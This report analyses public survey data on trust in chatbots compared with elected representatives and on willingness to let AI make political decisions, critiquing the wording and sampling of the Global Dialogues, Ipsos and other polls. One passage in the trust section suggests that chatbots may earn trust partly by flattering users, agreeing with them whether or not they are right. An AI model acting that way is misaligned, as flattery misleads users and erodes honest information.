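# Public attitudes toward AI in collective decisions: trust in chatbots and elected representatives, and the demand for oversight

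## What roles could AI play in collective decisions, and how is the public asked about them?

A collective decision is one that binds a whole group, such as a law, a budget or a local rule. In a democracy, citizens make these decisions themselves or elect people to make them. Since chatbots came into everyday use, researchers have been asking the public what part artificial intelligence (AI) should play, and the answers are hard to reconcile. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) reports that 58% of participants in the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys and discussions covering some 70 countries, trusted their chatbot, while only 30% trusted their elected representatives. Yet when the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit that runs the series, asked in a later round how people would most like community decisions handled,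 fewer than 4% picked an AI that decides on their behalf.

### Four roles for AI

AI can play several roles in a decision, so whether those two results conflict depends on which role people had in mind when they answered. Suppose a town has raised a local tax and must decide whether to spend the money on road repairs, a library or a flood barrier.

With AI assistance, people use AI to explain, translate or summarise information, but make the decision themselves. A resident might ask a chatbot how a proposed flood barrier would affect her street, or have it condense a long budget paper into two pages in her own language, before she votes.

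In AI mediation, AI runs or supports the discussion among residents. It might allocate speaking time, or draft a statement that both the library's supporters and the residents who want potholes fixed could sign. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of online dialogues among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. A language model drafted joint statements from the participants' own words, human experts reviewed the drafts, and the participants voted. Each final statement won at least 84% agreement on every side. The participants already worked for peace, so this result can't be generalized to Israelis or Palestinians at large.

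AI representation means that an AI speaks, argues or votes on behalf of one person. A resident who works evenings, for example, could send an AI to the budget meeting to argue for the library, and her neighbours could send their own. Under delegation, AI makes the decision in place of citizens or their representatives. It might use the revenue forecast and the condition of the roads to divide the budget, and its decision would bind everyone.

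The borders between these roles are not always sharp. Mediation comes close to delegation if the council adopts whatever common ground the AI has found without a further vote, a step the Collective Intelligence Project has asked people about. The project groups AI that decides and AI that represents people under "democratic surrender", and AI that helps with understanding under "democratic empowerment". These labels are loaded, and the first hides an important difference, since a resident who sends an AI to one meeting with strict instructions gives up much less control than a town that lets an AI set its budget.

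### Trust, acceptance and delegation

People can also hold different attitudes toward the same machine. Trust is the expectation that it will behave well, for instance by giving honest answers or serving the user's interests. Acceptance is the willingness to see it used in a particular role. Willingness to delegate goes further and means letting it make the decision. The resident in the example could, without contradiction, trust the chatbot's sums, accept it as a note-taker at the budget meeting and still refuse to let it spend the tax. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note more generally that what people think about a thing differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

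The wording of survey questions shows how easily trust in AI can be confused with belief in its competence. The Global Dialogues trust question asks whether chatbots act in people's best interests. A separate question, about competence, asks whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Someone could agree that it could and still want representatives to decide, because voters can remove them. Yet the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* presents answers to the competence question under a heading about trust. The project's publications also report different figures for what seems to be the same competence question. *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% agreement, while *Democracy and AI* gives 58%, the figure reported elsewhere for trust in chatbots.

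*Conditional Values* (2026) is stricter about wording. It analyses a question from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It avoids calling the answers "support" or "opposition" because judging AI's effect on society is not the same as backing a policy.

### Polls, experiments and deliberation

In an opinion poll, researchers put the same questions to a sample of a population and count the answers as given. The way they choose the sample strongly affects the results. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by post, from a random sample of addresses in a file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In March 2025, Pew approached 4,045 panel members for one survey and 3,605 answered, with a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. That margin is meaningful because the selection was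 random, but random selection doesn't stop people from refusing to take part. The response rate was 3% once Pew counted everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, conducted mainly by telephone, reached about 1,000 people in each country, roughly as many as a Global Dialogues round reaches worldwide.

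Even with a good sample, the reported share of people who view AI favourably depends on which respondents are counted. Of the 40,960 World Values Survey respondents in *Conditional Values*, 19,389 thought AI was good for humanity, 14,414 thought it was bad, and 4,730 had never heard of it. Before weighting, 57% of those who answered good or bad were favourable, compared with 47% of all respondents.

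Pollsters can build an experiment into the questionnaire. In a survey experiment on the town's tax, a randomly chosen half of the respondents would read that the council set the budget with advice from an AI, and the other half would read that the AI set it alone. Everyone would then rate how fair the decision was. Because the versions are assigned at random, a clear difference in the average ratings must come from the description. An ordinary poll cannot isolate a cause this way. However, the setup is artificial, because respondents are judging a paragraph and have no tax bill at stake.

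All of these methods measure the opinions people already hold, which on public policy are often poorly informed. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* attributes this to what the economist Anthony Downs called "rational ignorance", meaning that one citizen's view has so little effect on policy that studying the question is hardly worth the effort. The Deliberative Poll tries to find out what the public would think if it did study the question. Researchers survey a sample of people, brief them, have them discuss the issue in small moderated groups, and survey them again. A control group that takes no part in the discussion shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

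Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports on one such exercise, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with the technology company Meta and the Behavioral Insights Team. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, met by video in groups of about ten, questioned panels of competing experts and weighed proposals on matters such as whether chatbots should seem human. They became more positive about AI, and the views of users and non-users moved closer together. This kind of result describes what Germans or Brazilians might think after that particular briefing, which almost none of them have had, and it depends on which proposals the organisers choose. The discussion platform was also AI-assisted, so participants were judging AI while a form of it mediated their discussions.

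Members of a citizens' assembly, chosen largely by lot, learn about an issue, deliberate, and write their own recommendations. Assemblies are therefore a good source for the reasons and conditions people attach to a policy, but a poor way to estimate what share of the public holds a view. Their closing votes also need careful interpretation. *Dialogue to Decision*, an analysis of transcripts and votes from a student assembly, traced changes in delegates' votes to edits in the recommendations and to tactical shifts as well as to changed opinions. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, report that assemblies take months to prepare and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Their own substitute, an online "collective dialogue" with more than 1,500 Americans, took two weeks and cost about $10,000.

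### A Global Dialogues round, step by step

The Global Dialogues use the same kind of collective dialogue, on the same commercial platform, Remesh, with participants from all over the world. Some questions return every round so that answers can be compared across rounds. Others concern current topics, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* invites research labs, AI companies, civil society groups and governments to submit questions. Before Round 9, on AI and democracy, an assembly of practitioners in that field helped to shape the questions and, by the project's account, the "overall narrative", which is a reason to read the project's conclusions alongside the question wording. The team then has the questions translated into seven languages, partly by machine and partly by people who adapt them to local usage.

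Participants come from Prolific, a company with a panel of people who take part in online studies. Banks, writing for Prolific, explains that its staff divide the world into regions and allot places by population, so a region with 8.5% of the world's people gets 8.5% of the places. Where Prolific has many members, the staff also balance the sample by sex and country. Where it has few, places go to whoever in the region takes them first. The staff monitor the quotas and message members in regions that are behind. This gets the regional shares roughly right, but in regions with few members the mix of countries depends on who logs on early.

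A session lasts about half an hour. Participants answer multiple-choice questions and respond to open prompts in their own words, which the platform translates for the others. After each open prompt, they see other participants' statements and either mark whether they agree with a statement or choose the better of two.

If 1,000 people each write one statement, a full set of votes would run to about a million, so participants vote on a small fraction of the statements and software predicts the rest of their votes. The technique is similar to that used for film recommendations. If two people have voted alike on the statements both have seen, one person's vote on another statement is a clue to how the other would vote on it. The model also takes account of what the statements mean. Remesh describes its "percent agree" score as an estimate. In Global Dialogues results, the agreement percentages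 for written statements are therefore partly predictions, unlike the multiple-choice percentages, which are based on actual answers.

From the completed table of votes the analysts can work out agreement within each population group, by age, sex, region and so on. In the peacebuilding project Konya and colleagues ranked statements by their lowest group score:

a_min(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all groups G,

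where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. A statement with 80% support among the young and 45% among the old scores 45%, and loses to one that has 60% among both. The rule rewards breadth over enthusiasm. It is also fragile, as Konya and colleagues point out, because one mistaken prediction about one subgroup can sink a statement that would have bridged the main divide. The Collective Intelligence Project reports results in a similar form. One of the most widely endorsed explanations in Round 9 held that humans should decide because humans bear the consequences, and it drew agreement from at least 45% of every group measured. That is broad, although in some group the true figure may be short of half.

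The project publishes its data, so anyone can recount the multiple-choice answers. More than 500 people have used the dataset for research papers, games and AI benchmarks, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*.

*Democracy and AI* presents the rounds, unlike conventional polls, as a source of considered judgments that people form after encountering trade-offs and disagreement. Participants do encounter some of both when they read and vote on strangers' sentences, but they spend only half an hour on this, much less than in a Deliberative Poll. The procedure Banks describes also has no control group, so it cannot show whether the exchange changed anyone's mind.

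### Who the participants stand for

Round 9 had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. All belonged to Prolific's panel and had reliable internet access. They were disproportionately urban and comfortable online, and 67% were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges these limits and says the round is not a nationally representative opinion poll.

It has also gone some way to measuring the problem. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, compares the make-up of a sample with that of the world's population:

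GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of the sample in group i and qᵢ is that group's share of the population. If half the population is rural but only a fifth of the sample is, the index is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.7, which means that 30% of the sample would have to change places to put things right. Across the first seven rounds the Global Dialogues scored 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent. When Hadfield split people by country, gender and age at once, the score fell to between 0.33 and 0.36, a range that his own scale labels "poor". Some of that is unavoidable, since even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79 across so many small groups.

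Analysts can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but the results become less precise when a few answers carry a lot of weight. Hadfield calculates that after this correction, the roughly one thousand participants in a round give results only as precise as those from about 189 equally weighted participants. This raises the margin of error on a result near 50% from about 3 percentage points to about 7, according to the usual formula, which assumes random selection.

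Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project, and *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2025), an earlier software release, lists a co-author from Remesh. The people behind the series therefore also built the index that measures it, and to their credit, they report unflattering results. Their comparison with the World Values Survey is less careful. That survey scores lower, at about 0.20, because it covers fewer countries, but the Collective Intelligence Project prominently presents the difference as deliberate design outperforming convenience sampling. According to Hadfield's paper, the World Values Survey uses probability sampling, while the Global Dialogues use "online purposive sampling". After the same correction, a wave of the World Values Survey is equivalent to about 5,700 respondents.

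The people who take part from a given group may differ from the rest of that group, and no index of this type can detect that bias, as Hadfield acknowledges. This is probably the most serious weakness for questions about AI. A 60-year-old woman in rural Kenya who belongs to an online research panel is unlikely to see chatbots as her neighbours do. About half of Global Dialogues participants in 2025 used AI daily by choice, whereas more than one in ten of the World Values Survey respondents in *Conditional Values* had not heard of AI.

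Some of the project's publicity overstates how representative its samples are. *How the World Lives with AI* refers to "a representative sample of the globe", and *Democracy and AI* to the world's "most representative signal" of what people want from AI systems. The two pieces also give different totals, with more than 6,000 people over seven rounds in one and more than 10,000 over six in the other. Hadfield's counts for seven rounds add up to about 7,500. *Conditional Values* does not treat its 40,960 respondents as a probability sample of the world. It would be fairer to describe the participants in a Global Dialogues round as a regionally balanced group of online panel members.

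Such a group is still informative, though more about which answers people prefer than about the exact share of the public that would choose each one. In Round 9, 49.7% of participants preferred to make community decisions themselves with an AI explaining the issues, and 3.7% preferred to leave the decision to an AI. Older and less connected people might well have wanted the AI's help less often. But only a very unusual sample would show a gap of 46 points if the wider public saw little difference between the two options.

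## Do people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives?

When surveys ask about both, people generally say they trust chatbots more than politicians, but the level of trust varies widely between surveys. When the polling company Ipsos (2026) added chatbots to its regular list of professions, an average of 23% of people across 31 countries called them trustworthy, against 13% for politicians. Headlines tend to use the much higher figure of 58% from the Global Dialogues, often to make claims that the participants' answers don't support.

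### What the 58% measures

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, a summary of seven rounds, says "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives." CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* reprinted the sentence in August 2026. Most readers would take it to mean that each participant compared the two and 58% trusted chatbots more.

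Other accounts of the same research give separate figures for chatbots and elected officials. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes Round 4, which focused on relationships between humans and AI. The project ran this round in May 2025 with about 1,050 people. Of these, 58% said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said the same of elected officials. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same figures, which nearly match those Banks reports.

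The project's description of its method also suggests that people rated chatbots and leaders separately. In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project explains that it asked people how much they trusted or distrusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and asked the same about faith and community leaders. The 58% is therefore almost certainly the share of participants who trusted their chatbot. Someone then seems to have turned a comparison between two totals into a statement about individuals.

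The difference matters because the totals alone don't reveal how many people trust the chatbot and not the politician. Suppose that everyone answers yes or no, that 58 people in 100 trust chatbots and that 28 trust representatives. If b is the number who trust both, then

number who trust only the chatbot = 58 − b.

The 58 people who trust the chatbot and the 28 who trust representatives need not overlap, since the two numbers add up to less than 100. So b, the number who trust both, can be as low as 0. It can't be higher than 28, because only 28 people trust representatives. The number who trust only the chatbot is therefore between 30 and 58.

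| Out of 100 people | Nobody trusts both | The two answers are unrelated | Everyone who trusts representatives also trusts chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust both | 0 | 16 | 28 |
| Trust only the chatbot | 58 | 42 | 30 |
| Trust only representatives | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Trust neither | 14 | 30 | 42 |

On a yes/no scale, the published headline would be true only if nobody trusted both their representative and their chatbot, which would be odd. If the two answers were independent, 42% would trust only the chatbot. If some people are more trusting than others, and so tend to trust both, the figure would be closer to 30%. It would rise above 42% only if people who distrusted their representatives were more likely than others to trust chatbots.

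A yes/no count misses some participants who trust chatbots more than their representatives. A participant who strongly trusts her chatbot and somewhat trusts her representative is counted as trusting both. Someone who feels neutral about chatbots and distrusts politicians also ranks chatbots higher. With such people included, the share who rank chatbots higher could be more than 58%, and the headline could even be right by coincidence. An analyst could settle the matter by using the project's published data to count the participants who rated their chatbot higher than their representatives.

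Tech and Social Cohesion's article makes a smaller error in its opening, which reports that "thirty percent more people" trust their chatbot than their representative. The gap is 30 percentage points (58% versus 28%), so slightly more than twice as many people trust their chatbot.

### How firm the Global Dialogues figures are

The 58% also comes from a single round, and it looks high compared with other rounds. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines Rounds 3, 4 and 6, with 3,076 participants in total, and puts trust in chatbots at 50%. If trust was 58% in Round 4, it must have averaged about 46% in the other two. The Index gives a third figure, 55%, compared with 34% for AI companies.

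Some of this movement may be chance. Hadfield's calculation of the precision of a weighted round implies a margin of error of about 7 points, so sampling error could account for the difference between 50% and 55%. The subject of Round 4 may also have affected the answers. Participants were asked about emotional support, companionship and whether a chatbot might be self-aware, and thinking about a chatbot's comforting replies may have made them more willing to credit it with good intentions. "About half" is a safer summary of the three rounds than 58%. But the 30-point lead over elected officials is far too large for sampling error of this size to explain.

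The project has also compared trust in chatbots with trust in other people and institutions. Only family doctors and public research institutions scored higher. Elected representatives, civil servants, corporations and faith leaders all scored lower. Trust in chatbots was about 12 points higher than trust in faith and community leaders, and distrust was about 13 points lower.

Participants judged whether each actor on the list would serve the participants' own interests. Family doctors and chatbots deal with one person at a time, but a civil servant who refuses a building permit may be doing the job well and still seem, to the applicant, to be acting against his interests.

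### A much lower level in the Ipsos index

Ipsos has published its Global Trustworthiness Index since 2018, and the seventh edition, released on 17 September 2026, is the first to include chatbots. It found that 23% of people considered chatbots trustworthy and 40% considered them untrustworthy. Politicians ranked last, with 13% considering them trustworthy, behind social media influencers (14%) and advertising executives (15%). Doctors ranked first with 58%, followed by scientists (57%) and teachers (53%).

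The ranking is the same in France, where trust is even lower. In Ipsos' *Médecins, politiques, IA* (2026), 15% of respondents find AI agents trustworthy, compared with 8% for politicians, 6% for influencers and 70% for doctors. Chauvin (2026), in *Un sondage l'affirme*, also reports 10% for government ministers. Chauvin's headline is that the French trust their AI more than their politicians. This is true of the averages, but only about one French person in seven finds AI assistants trustworthy.

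In the United States, politicians again finished last, and Ipsos' *Professions Americans do and don’t trust* (2026) describes trust in chatbots there as very low and below the international average. Chatbots lead politicians by an average of 10 points across the 31 countries, but politicians may do better than chatbots in some of them, because the least trusted groups vary by country. The police are among the least trusted in Indonesia and South Africa, and bankers are in the bottom three in Hungary and Singapore.

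The answer scale may be one reason trust in chatbots is around 50% in one series and 23% in another. In Ipsos' *Global Trustworthiness Index 2023* (2023), people rated each group from 1, very trustworthy, to 5, very untrustworthy. Ipsos counted only the 1s and 2s as trust, and left anyone who chose 3 out of both the trust and distrust totals. For chatbots in 2026, those totals add up to 63%, so 37% took neither side. Even if those people had all picked a side, in the same proportions as everyone else, trust would still have been below 40%. The Global Dialogues question seems to have had a middle option too, because the chatbot's published lead over faith leaders in trust differs by almost a point from faith leaders' lead in distrust. With only two possible answers, the two gaps would have been equal.

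Online recruitment cannot explain much of the difference either, since Ipsos also interviews online. Ipsos warned in 2023 that its samples in 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, tended to be more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The mix of countries probably explains more of the difference. The nine countries where a majority called chatbots untrustworthy are all English-speaking or European. The Global Dialogues allot places by regional population, so relatively few participants come from Europe and North America.

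The wording of the questions may matter most. Ipsos asks whether a whole category is trustworthy "in your country" and lists the chatbot among occupations, which people naturally compare with one another. The Global Dialogues question is about acting in a person's best interests, and accounts of the results refer to "their" chatbot. A person might think that the chatbot she uses every day serves her honestly but that chatbots in general spread nonsense in her country.

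Wording affects politicians' scores as well. The OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026) reports that 37% of people across its member countries have high or moderately high trust in their parliament. That is nearly three times the Ipsos figure for politicians and well above the Ipsos figure for chatbots. The surveys cover different countries and use different scales, so the comparison doesn't establish that people trust parliaments more than chatbots. It does suggest that "politicians" is about the least favourable term a survey could use for elected representatives.

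Lau and Nugroho (2026), in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, also urge caution in comparing countries, because awareness and use of AI differ so much that a question that makes sense in one country may confuse people in another. The polling company Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is now asking the same questions in more than 140 countries. Until those results appear, the figures of 15% in France and 23% globally suggest a difference in mood, but the gap may not be exactly 8 points.

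### Why chatbots outrank politicians

Part of the explanation is that people trust politicians so little that almost anything added to a trust ranking would place above them. Ipsos (2024) found that 15% of people across 32 countries thought politicians trustworthy, and that politicians had come last in every edition of the survey since 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

There is not yet enough evidence to say that trust is moving from politicians to machines, although several writers suggest it is. Project Liberty's newsletter describes trust as flowing away from institutions and toward "digital companions". The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that this may be one of the most significant transfers of institutional trust in recent history, though it allows that it is too early to tell. Chauvin, following the French broadcaster CNews, describes the trust curves for politicians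 and chatbots as crossing. But Ipsos first asked about chatbots in 2026, so its data cannot yet show whether trust in them is rising. Trust in chatbots can also grow without trust in politicians falling, and the OECD finds that average trust in parliaments stayed roughly level between 2021 and 2025, the years in which chatbots came into everyday use.

In France, trust in chatbots and trust in elected representatives are both well below the international average, whereas one would expect chatbots to do better where politicians do worse if disappointment with politicians drove people toward AI. Trust in regulation follows a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while people in North America and Europe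 are more sceptical. The theory could still hold for individuals. Within France, the people angriest with politicians could be the ones who trust chatbots most. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about both, preferably more than once, several years apart.

A more promising explanation for the trust itself is that people have found chatbots useful. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of people regularly use AI on purpose, at work, for study or in private life. About half of respondents, however, don't feel they understand AI or when and how it is used. Many users must therefore be judging it by results. They ask for help with a letter, get a decent one, and conclude that the chatbot is on their side. Few people can judge their member of parliament this way, because few have ever asked theirs for anything.

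Chatbots can also be useful on political topics. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Participants judged true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then judged the claims again. Their knowledge of the topics they had researched improved by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. Users therefore have some grounds for thinking that their chatbot informs them well.

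In the Global Dialogues, 44.5% of people reported feeling more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain. An assistant that agrees with its user will seem helpful whether or not the user is right. A representative with 100,000 constituents can't agree with them all, and political opponents point out the representative's failures in public. Some of chatbots' advantage in trust may therefore come from flattery, but these figures don't measure how much, because people can also become more certain by learning something true.

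Experience using AI can't fully explain trust in it either. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so their use may result from their trust. Surveys that measure both only once can't show which leads to the other.

Another reason, according to Chauvin, is that some users believe AI is neutral and gives them plain facts, free of electoral ambition and party interests. Chauvin calls this a mirage, and a test by the Dutch data protection authority supports that view. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), the authority compared several chatbots with established websites that match voters to parties. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots named either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA as the best match. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. Parties such as the liberal VVD and D66 barely appeared.

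The Dutch public seems to doubt that chatbots are politically neutral. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people, of whom 77% were unlikely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, 13% might ask, and 10% were likely to. Among people aged 55 and over, only 5.9% were likely to. This counts against a widespread belief in chatbots' neutrality, since people who saw them as impartial experts on politics would have an obvious reason to consult one before an election. But it doesn't disprove it, because the Dutch also have voting-advice websites, and people may think a source is fair and still prefer to make up their own minds. People may also hold a weaker belief, that a chatbot is no judge of politics but at least isn't seeking their vote.

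The explanation that fits the most evidence is that people mean different things by trusting a tool and trusting an office-holder. In the town with the extra tax to spend, a resident near the river asks her chatbot about the flood barrier. Its answer can focus entirely on her needs, but her councillor has to weigh her house against the potholes on the other side of town. If the councillor votes for the roads, the resident may fairly say that the councillor failed to act in her best interests, even though the decision was sound. The chatbot doesn't have to disappoint her in this way because it doesn't decide how to spend the money.

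Round 4 supports this reading. Only 38% of its participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives, so at least 20% must have trusted the chatbot without believing it would govern better.

Feeling heard may be part of the difference too. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2024 OECD survey in which 69% of people who felt they had a say in what government does reported high or moderately high trust, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. This is a correlation, and people who trust the government may be more likely to believe that it listens. But if feeling heard does increase trust, that would help explain why a chatbot scores well on a question about a person's own interests. A chatbot answers everyone immediately, at any hour, although talking to it gives people no influence over their town's budget.

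These explanations overlap, and no survey has yet separated them. A survey experiment could start to do so by asking about the chatbot and the councillor in the same role. Half the respondents would rate how much they trust each to explain the flood barrier, and the other half would rate how much they trust each to choose between the barrier and the library. If the chatbot's lead were smaller or absent on the second task, much of the current gap would come from comparing an adviser with a decision-maker.

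### The chatbot and its maker

Among Global Dialogues participants, 55% trust AI chatbots and about 34% trust AI companies, so at least 21% trust chatbots but not the companies that make them. *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that participants also rated AI companies below traditional corporations and worried about misuse of their data and about manipulation.

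Again the questions differed slightly. The project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, and whether AI companies can be expected "to do what is right". The second is a broader moral standard, because a company could serve its customers well and still fail it, for instance by underpaying its workers or using other people's writing without permission. This difference may explain some of the 21-point gap, although the project found a gap in three separate rounds.

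Polls from 2026 confirm that people judge AI separately from the people behind it, but the polls differ on which is trusted more. In the Ipsos index, 31% of people across the 31 countries called tech entrepreneurs trustworthy and 25% called them untrustworthy. Tech entrepreneurs ranked ninth among 22 professions, above business leaders in general and above chatbots, but the category includes founders of local delivery apps as well as heads of AI companies. In the United States, where many of the best-known technology executives live, only 22% called them trustworthy and 38% untrustworthy. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) likewise reports that people surveyed in Europe and the United States distrust both AI and the executives who promote it, and trust AI's makers even less than AI itself.

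The name used in the survey question probably explains some of this disagreement. For *AI Trust Report 2026*, the polling company Morning Consult asked people whether they trust each AI brand "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026). Many people take a brand to mean both the product and the company, so this question can't separate trust in one from trust in the other. The term "AI company" brings to mind a business with something to sell, while "tech entrepreneur" suggests a person who has built something.

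Where people do trust the chatbot more than the company, it is probably because they know the chatbot from using it and the company from the news. Most of the chatbot's answers are useful or at least harmless, while the news stories are about lawsuits, lost jobs and the collection of personal data. The company also has an obvious interest in making money from its users. Users don't see that interest on the screen, and those who don't know how AI works may not connect the chatbot's friendly tone with choices the company has made.

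It can be reasonable to trust a chatbot while distrusting the company that makes it, just as a driver can rely on a car's brakes and still expect the manufacturer to overcharge for repairs. But an AI company can change how a chatbot behaves for all its users overnight, whereas a car manufacturer can't easily alter the brakes after a sale. The Collective Intelligence Project calls the gap in trust a vulnerability because people may come to depend on a product controlled by a company whose intentions they doubt. Distrust of the company could also protect people if it led them to check what the chatbot tells them, but the trust ratings don't show whether it does.

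## Would people let AI decide in place of politicians?

Depending on the survey, from 4% to 51% of people are willing to let AI make decisions that politicians make now. Much of this range comes from differences in the questions. Support was highest when AI would take only some of the seats in parliament and respondents were told that it would serve people's interests. Support almost disappeared when people could also choose to make the decision themselves.

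### European surveys since 2019

An early and much-quoted figure comes from the Center for the Governance of Change at Spain's IE University. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that a quarter of respondents in eight countries would prefer AI to make important decisions about the running of their country. In the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, the share was one in three. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports that the poll surveyed 2,500 adults in January 2019, but it describes AI as making policy decisions "instead of politicians" in one place and as "guiding" politicians in another. Only the first description means delegating decisions to AI rather than using it for assistance.

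In January 2021, IE University surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States for *European Tech Insights 2021*. It asked what they thought of cutting the number of members in their national parliament and giving the freed seats to an AI algorithm with access to their data "to maximise your interests". Among Europeans, 51% were in favour (16% strongly and 35% somewhat). In China 75% were in favour, while 60% of Americans were against.

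The summary at the front of the 2021 report describes this as majority support for "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms". But respondents were asked about giving up only some of the seats, and the question didn't say how many, so one person may have imagined five and another half the chamber. The wording also presupposed that the algorithm would work in the respondent's interest, which many people doubt that politicians do. There was no "don't know" option, so people who had never thought about the idea had to choose a side.

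The results therefore don't show that support doubled in two years, because the order of the countries changed too much. Dutch, German and British respondents were more willing than average to prefer AI in 2019, yet majorities in all three countries opposed giving it seats in 2021. In the UK 31% were in favour, compared with 66% in Spain. National opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two years, and a change of question is the simpler explanation. The national samples were also small, at about 250 people each. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and these respondents came from commercial online panels.

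Other answers from 2021 seem inconsistent with a settled wish to be governed by AI. Only 15% of Europeans would rather have a robot than a human drive them home in a taxi. About a third preferred AI to a human for deciding on their welfare payments or work visa, and a quarter preferred it for a mortgage, although they had just been told in the question that AI is often more accurate than humans. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine being refused a mortgage than being represented in parliament by an algorithm.

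Later editions covered specific public services. In the 2024 survey, more than 3,000 people in ten European countries could choose between full automation, AI with some human supervision, and no AI (Davies, 2024). According to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), full automation had the support of at most 25% of respondents, for matching job seekers with vacancies, compared with 12% for setting welfare benefits and 8% for parole. Including people who wanted human supervision raises support to 79% for job matching and 59% for welfare, but only 36% for parole. Support for unsupervised AI is also low in the United States. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* finds that fewer than one in ten Americans would let it make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

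### A poll of young American voters

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a telephone and online survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Of those surveyed, 41% would support giving an advanced AI control of most public policy decisions, ten points below the European 51%. Another 49% would oppose it, and 10% were not sure.

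Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full question. Rasmussen first told respondents that advances in AI have led some to suggest a more influential role for it in society, and that "Many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of federal and state government officials", as well as agencies and politicians. It then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give it to an AI system. Respondents thus heard a complaint about politicians but none about AI, and they were judging a better AI than the one they knew. Both could have raised support, though the blunt phrase "take power away" could have put some people off. To measure the effect of the introduction, Rasmussen would have had to leave it out for a randomly chosen half of the sample.

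The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question from "If AI continues to improve" onwards, without the introduction, so its readers could not see the problem. The survey found that 49% of respondents opposed giving AI power over policy, 56% over rights and 56% over the military. The article reported that at least six in ten were opposed, but the share reaches about six in ten only if people who were not sure count as opponents.

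The other two proposals were more drastic. Thirty-six percent of respondents supported having AI determine individuals' rights, including speech and religious practice, and 35% supported having it control all of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. Both shares are close to the 41% for policy decisions, so many respondents may have been expressing a general mood, or agreeing without much thought, rather than weighing each plan.

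The Heartland Institute, which sponsored the poll, is a free-market think tank, and the published results also credit the website StoppingSocialism.com. Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre behind the poll, called the results "stunning" and saw in them an "AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans. Heartland opposes giving AI this power and uses the poll to warn against it, so a high figure suits its argument. That doesn't make the count wrong, and Rasmussen published the wording, but it is a reason to read the question's introduction as carefully as the percentage.

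Conservatives were the most willing to let AI control policy, at 55%, compared with 45% of moderates and 28% of liberals. Kendal's explanation is that conservatives are more cynical about institutions and more open to radical reform. But Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2025, so conservatives were endorsing a plan to take power from lawmakers mostly on their own side. They may distrust government whoever runs it, but the survey didn't ask people for their reasons.

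A poll of American adults of all ages suggests much less confidence. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% trusted it to make unbiased ones. Setting public policy requires decisions that are both ethical and unbiased. Younger people may well be more trusting, but the difference between age groups would have to be large for these answers to be consistent with a firm wish for government by AI.

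### Helping legislators or replacing them

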